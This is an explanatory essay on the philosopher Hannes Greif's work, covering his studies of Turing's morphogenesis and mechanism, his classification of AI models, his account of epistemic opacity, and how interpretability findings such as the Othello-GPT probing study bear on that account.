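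Turing calculated the results for a ring of twenty cells, where the concentrations can form a stationary wave. He suggested that the tentacles of *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, grow where the activator peaks. Later researchers produced such patterns in chemical experiments and found evidence of Turing's mechanism in the skin markings of angelfish and the formation of digits. But *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis* notes, following the editor of Turing's morphogenetic papers, that the 1952 paper is mostly about pattern. A peak of activator may mark where a tentacle grows without explaining its shape.

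Scholars disagree about whether this process is itself a computation. Greif wrote that anyone who thinks so "will have to look somewhere else than Turing". *Alan Turing's Legacy* (2012) grants that Turing made no such claim, but still treats morphogenesis as a kind of computing. *Counting with Cilia* argues that computation was already implicit in Turing's system, because reacting and diffusing chemicals can work as an analogue computer. Greif could accept this last point and still be right about what Turing believed, because it concerns what chemicals can do.

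### Why Thompson and not Darwin?

In the 2023 paper, Greif and his two colleagues ask why Turing took up embryology, and why he followed Thompson when cyberneticists such as Ashby preferred Darwin. Part of their answer is biographical. At ten, Turing received a children's science book by Edwin Brewster, who described the body as made of "little living bricks" and admitted that nobody knew how the bricks find out when and where to grow. At school he turned to chemistry and physics, and a list of his library loans includes no biology. He had read Thompson by the outbreak of the Second World War, but it is not known who introduced him to the book.

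Greif and his colleagues also think that growth was easier to model than natural selection. One can watch a single organism develop from beginning to end. Selection acts on populations over many generations, and it is hard to say what a population's boundaries are or which features of the environment mattered. Turing never made this comparison himself, and it explains less than it may seem to, because Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had published mathematical theories of selection by 1931. But those theories dealt with how traits spread through a population, and Turing wanted to know how a pattern arises in one body.

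Turing's own statements are better evidence. In February 1951 he wrote that his theory of embryology "yields more easily to treatment" than the brain does, and he was about to get a new computer on which to test it. With the botanist C. W. Wardlaw, he pointed out that unrelated plants often have similar structures, which a common chemical process could explain but common genes could not. He also told his student Robin Gandy that he wanted to "defeat the argument from design". Greif and his colleagues take this to mean that he rejected special life forces and built-in purposes, and his paper with Wardlaw does say that the general laws of physics and chemistry apply to organisms.

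Greif and his colleagues see a tension here. They associate Thompson with organicism, the view that biologists must study an organism as a whole to understand it, whereas Turing explained patterns by the interactions of their smallest parts. They resolve the tension by proposing that Turing took a problem from the organicists and solved it by mechanistic means. However, the tension may have been smaller than they suppose. They call Cambridge's Theoretical Biology Club organicist, but Ball (2015), in *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*, describes its members as open to a reductive, physicist's approach to biology.

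Greif and his colleagues make their boldest claim when they argue that Turing left room for aspects of life and mind that no mechanism explains. They cite a student essay of about 1932 in which he speculated about spirit acting on atoms in the brain, a conversation in 1941 in which he seemed to wonder whether Fibonacci numbers have a real significance in nature, and the remark in his 1950 paper that the evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming". None of this is strong evidence, because the essay is early, the conversation is second-hand, and Greif himself had called the 1950 paper's approach playful and informal. He and his colleagues concede that the evidence is too scattered to support firm conclusions about Turing's metaphysics.

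### From growth to the brain

In the next joint paper, *Selection, growth and form*, Greif, Kubiak and Stacewicz (2024) connect Turing's 1948 networks with his 1952 chemistry and call the two theories an "unequal couple". The network theory borrows from Darwin, because training keeps some random changes and discards others. The chemical theory relies on Thompson's laws of form. But Turing's computational method could in principle model both.

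The brain also links the two, since the networks imitate how it learns and morphogenesis might explain how it grows. Turing made this connection himself in his February 1951 letter to the zoologist J. Z. Young. He wrote that an embryo must be able to grow whatever structure the brain has, and he hoped his new theory would show how this limits the brain's structure. He died in 1954 without working the idea out.

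Greif and his colleagues argue that the two theories together suggest that thinking is something living bodies do, although Turing's method could not address it directly in those terms. They explore ways to join the theories more closely, using John von Neumann's cellular automata (grids of cells that change state according to their neighbours' states) and more recent machines that imitate living things. They conclude that, on Turing's terms, whether intelligent machinery is possible depends on what initiative is and on how the machine is physically realised. The letter to Young shows that Turing wanted to connect the two subjects, but Greif and his colleagues constructed the combined theory. In 2023 they had doubted whether his model of growth would scale up to something as complex as a brain.

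### Was Turing a mechanist?

The third joint paper takes up the philosophical question directly. Classical mechanists such as Descartes described the material world as if it were a machine. Turing used "mechanical" in a narrower sense, for procedures that a computing machine could carry out. Stacewicz and colleagues derive five criteria from his work and check his own models against them:

| Criterion | Morphogenesis | Unorganised machines |
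|---|---|---|
| Serves a goal | No | Yes |
| Works in discrete steps | No, quantities vary continuously | Yes |
| Finite | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic | As a simplification | Not entirely |
| Closed to outside influence | Apart from the initial disturbance | Not necessarily |

Neither model meets all five, and Greif and his colleagues conclude that Turing was an eclectic who used mechanism as a method. The result for unorganised machines depends on where one draws the boundary. The three-unit network above always follows its rule, and unpredictability comes only from a trainer or a random search.

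Their other main case comes from mathematics. In 1939, Turing wrote that mathematicians cannot do without intuition, because no mechanical system can prove every truth about numbers. He imagined a computing machine attached to an "oracle", a black box that answers questions no computing machine can answer. The philosopher B. Jack Copeland counts the combination as a machine and concludes that Turing was a mechanist in a wider sense. Stacewicz and colleagues reply that, according to Turing, the oracle "cannot be a machine". But in the next sentence Turing called the combined device "a new kind of machine", so on this point the text supports Copeland more than they acknowledge.

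They are more convincing about the brain. Copeland holds that, in Turing's view, the brain is computationally equivalent to a universal machine with an oracle. But Turing never described how an oracle would work, and when he discussed brains he spoke of imitating them. In 1951, for example, he suggested that a machine could appear to have free will if its behaviour depended on something like a roulette wheel.

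In 2024, Edgar Daylight took the opposite extreme from Copeland, arguing that Turing was an idealist, partly because he read idealists such as Arthur Eddington. Stacewicz and colleagues answer that Turing also read materialists, and that Daylight does not say which kind of idealism he means. They find it more plausible that Turing believed in both matter and mind, without ranking one above the other. This fits poorly with their own starting hypothesis that he stayed agnostic about what things ultimately are. Turing's writings support the agnostic reading better.

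### The announced book

*Organic Forms and the Adaptive Mind*, the book that KUL lists as in preparation, does not seem to have been published. As of June 2026, Greif's PhilPeople publication list included neither the book nor any paper dated 2025 or 2026, though the list may be incomplete.

The comparison with Ashby that gave the grant its title also remains unfinished. In 2023, the three authors announced a further paper on Turing and early British cybernetics, but the only later item on the list with Ashby in its title is a German version of Greif's conference chapter, also from 2023.

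## What does Greif say about today's AI and its risks?

Greif writes about AI mainly as a philosopher of science. He asks what people can learn from a system whose workings they cannot follow, which philosophers call an epistemically opaque system. A neural network, for example, may classify images very accurately even though nobody can explain how. Greif argues that people could understand every calculation in a model and still not know what they can learn from it about the world, whereas many engineers treat opacity as a problem of complicated calculations.

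### Four uses of models in AI

Greif began with *Exploring Minds* (completed in 2019, published in 2021), an article that sorts the ways researchers use AI systems as models of thought.

One of the two distinctions in his classification is between material and formal models. Material models observably resemble their subjects, while formal models share only an abstract structure with them. For example, the same equation describes a vibrating elliptical membrane and a balancing acrobat, although the two look nothing alike.

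Researchers may also build a model either to apply a theory they already have or to work towards one they lack. Physicists were working towards a theory of light when they modelled it on sound. They supposed that light travels through an "ether", as sound travels through air. Later research did not confirm the ether, but the comparison had given physicists predictions to test.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four cells:

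| | Applies a theory | Helps to find a theory |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Turing's imitation game | Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network |
| Formal | The "physical symbol system" of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon | The Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved theorems |

The perceptron's units stood for nerve cells, so researchers could use it to form hypotheses about real brains. Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theory Machine with J. C. Shaw in the 1950s, and Greif reads it as a model of how any intelligent system might solve logical problems, whether or not it has a brain. In the 1970s, Newell and Simon proposed that thinking consists in manipulating meaningful symbols according to rules, which would mean that a theory of computation is already a theory of thought.

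The imitation game is material because the machine's conversation resembles a person's. Greif counts it as theory-guided because he reads it as a demonstration of Turing's theory of computation. This fits poorly with his classification of the perceptron, which depends on whether researchers have a theory of the mind. Turing had none, so by that measure the imitation game would not be theory-guided.

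The same kind of machine can also belong in different cells, depending on its purpose. Deep neural networks, which have many layers of units, belong with the Logic Theory Machine when engineers use them to label photographs, because the layers need not match anything in the brain. If a psychologist uses a similar network to study how people form abstract categories, it belongs with the perceptron. Greif accepts that the approaches blend into one another.

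He used the classification to suggest why symbolic AI lost its standing as a science of the mind. He thought its supporters had imposed a single theory from above when they could have used models to explore new phenomena. He offered this as an idea worth pursuing and did not check it against the history in detail. In 2024 he developed the classification further in a chapter for a German handbook.

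### What is opaque, and to whom?

The most widely cited definition of epistemic opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is opaque to someone who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that matter for what that person is trying to find out. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are.

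In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* (2022), Greif asked what is opaque in such cases. Users may be unable to follow a model's internal operations, or unable to tell what the model represents. These problems can occur separately. A network's predictions may make sense to a user who cannot follow its calculations. Greif gave the opposite example in a chapter of *Ethical Aspects of AI* (2025), a collection that Stacewicz edited. Some simulations are simple enough to follow but contain parameters that correspond to nothing physical, so observers don't know why the simulations give good results.

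He also asked to whom a model is opaque, since people differ in what they know and what they want from it. If a bank uses a neural network to assess loan applications, an engineer may want to know which part of the network causes errors, while an applicant wants to know which facts counted against her. An explanation that satisfies the engineer could be useless to the applicant.

Some limits affect everyone, because human brains can take in only so much information. Greif therefore understood essential opacity as a practical limit on particular agents in particular circumstances. Humphreys had considered the possibility of a science that AI systems could follow but humans could not.

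### Water pipes and universal machines

Greif set out his main argument in a longer article the same year. He compared computer models with analogue models from the mid-twentieth century, such as Ashby's homeostat and the MONIAC. The MONIAC was the economist Bill Phillips's hydraulic model of a national economy, in which water flowing through tubes and valves represented the movement of money.

The philosopher Max Black held that such models work by isomorphism. Each relevant part of the model corresponds to exactly one part of the original, and the relations between the parts are the same in both. Anyone who opens a valve in the MONIAC and watches a tank fill up can therefore tell what is being claimed about the economy, even if the claim is false.

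Digital computers are useful because they are universal machines, not tied to a particular subject. The same instruction to add two numbers can be part of a weather model or an epidemic model, so nobody can tell from the instruction what the program is about. Greif compares the parts of an analogue model to brush strokes, each of which can depict something. The basic elements of a computer model are more like letters, which have no such meaning until they form words.

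On this view, opacity has two sources. One is complexity, which researchers in "explainable AI" try to reduce or describe in simpler terms. The other is the computer's universality, which means that the steps alone do not determine what the model represents, even if every step is clear.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the proper counterpart of a valve in a computer model is a variable, not a machine instruction. A programmer writing a climate simulation chooses one variable to stand for temperature and another for air pressure, much as Phillips chose his tanks. Greif says that people can establish such links only at the level of a model's interpreted output, but the programmer makes this choice before the program runs. Greif's argument is stronger for neural networks, because training sets millions of numbers that no programmer has given a meaning.

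Greif's own standard is intelligibility to users. He adapted it from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Someone who understands the MONIAC can say roughly what a tax rise will do without measuring any water.

He applied this standard to two current approaches that use neural networks. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and passes on only the errors, much as some image formats store a pixel only where it differs from a prediction. Its supporters claim that their networks partly match the structure of processing in the cortex, so anyone who understands the model also understands a hypothesis about the brain. Engineers, by contrast, build deep neural networks mostly to solve problems, and they freely add layers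 and mechanisms that no brain has.

Greif concluded that the transparency of these models depends mainly on what people build them for, not on their computational properties. In a conference abstract about two contrasting cases from AI, he announced "a qualified defence of epistemic opacity". He thinks a model that nobody can break down into steps may still be useful to science if researchers can establish its validity in some other way.

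However, his comparison does not separate the effect of a model's purpose from the effect of its complexity. By his own account, predictive processing models are also less complex, and this alone might make them easier to grasp. The deep networks he mentions as models of human vision are not a clean control either, because researchers restrict the number of layers to suit the brain, so purpose and complexity again change together. An intelligible model can also be wrong, and Greif conceded that nobody had yet independently verified the predictive processing models.

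### Looking inside a neural network

Greif published these papers in 2022, and researchers have since learned much more about how neural networks work internally. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review findings from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what networks compute. They do not discuss Greif, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply to him. But the findings they review are relevant to his view that a better understanding of a network's internal workings may not show what the network represents.

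One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers didn't give it the rules or a board. Players of Othello turn over any discs they trap between their own, so a single move can flip many discs. The model still reliably produced legal moves, even in games whose openings the researchers had kept out of its training.

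To find out how, researchers used probes, which are small separate programs trained to detect a fact from a network's internal activity. Simple probes did badly at detecting whether a disc was black or white, but they were almost perfectly accurate when another team had them detect whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The researchers then altered the model's internal record of a disc, and the model switched to moves that were legal only on the altered board.

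Beckmann and Queloz also plotted the internal directions the probes found for each square, and saw a grid that resembled the board. They caution that they haven't shown the model uses this layout, and that the probing method might produce part of the pattern.

This is good evidence against the strongest version of Greif's claim. The network came to contain something close to the isomorphism he associates with machines like the MONIAC, even though nobody designed it to represent a board. Researchers discovered this by studying its internal activity. Greif focuses on designers' purposes and underrates what people can find out about a network afterwards.

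Other details of the Othello study support Greif. He wrote that people can resolve the opacity that comes from universality only with help from outside the model, if at all. The researchers had such help, because they knew what an Othello board looks like and used correct board positions to train the probes. They found a pattern across many units, which is more like a word than a letter. Greif also allows an exception for computational subjects, and Othello, with its fixed rules and 64 squares, is close to being one. A biologist who trains a network on poorly understood proteins may not know what to probe for.

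Understanding one part of a model also doesn't make the whole model intelligible. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel. To add 36 and 59, for instance, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of the sum with separate calculations of its final digits. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb are enough by then. Users therefore can't tell from a correct answer which mechanism produced it, and Beckmann and Queloz think this is a reason to trust such models less than people who reason from a few general principles.

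### Transparency as an ideal

Greif's 2025 chapter, which originated at a September 2024 conference on ethics and AI at his university, compares what philosophers in different fields mean by transparency. Some hold that thoughts are transparent because people can tell by reflection alone whether two of their thoughts have the same content. Others hold that experience is transparent because people look straight through it to the world.

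Greif found a biological sense of "transparent" more useful for AI. In this sense, an environment is transparent to an animal if it is regular enough for the animal to benefit from tracking what matters to it. This depends on the animal's senses as well as its surroundings, as in Greif's account of informational environments. Applied to AI, this sense makes transparency a "regulative ideal", a goal that guides people but takes a different form in each situation. Greif contrasts this with an absolute standard that every model would have to meet.

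Humphreys had suggested that superior non-human agents might understand models that humans cannot. Greif accepts that some limits may apply only to human brains, but adds that some mathematical problems may be unsolvable for any agent, including an AI, "even the most advanced and superior one". He doesn't say which problems these are, and doubts that humans can know. This goes beyond his 2022 view that essential opacity is a practical limit on particular agents.

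### Greif on AI risk

The remark about superior AI is about what such a system could know and does not cover the harm it might do. Greif does not seem to have taken a public position on superintelligence, catastrophic risk, regulation or alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend). Other contributors to the 2025 volume wrote about superintelligence and AI law.

He comes closest to policy in an undated abstract, *The Meanings of Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He distinguishes technical requirements and ethical or political demands from epistemic norms, which concern what people need to know or understand. He argues that people have to spell out the epistemic norms to respond to the other demands. For example, a law that only required banks to use "transparent" AI would leave open whether they must publish their algorithms or explain to applicants what a score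 means. Greif's distinction makes this gap easier to see, but he doesn't propose how lawmakers should fill it.

His most general comment on the importance of AI is in the earlier *Environments of Intelligence*, where he held that computers are notable for how they change human perception and thought, rather than for the possibility that they might think.
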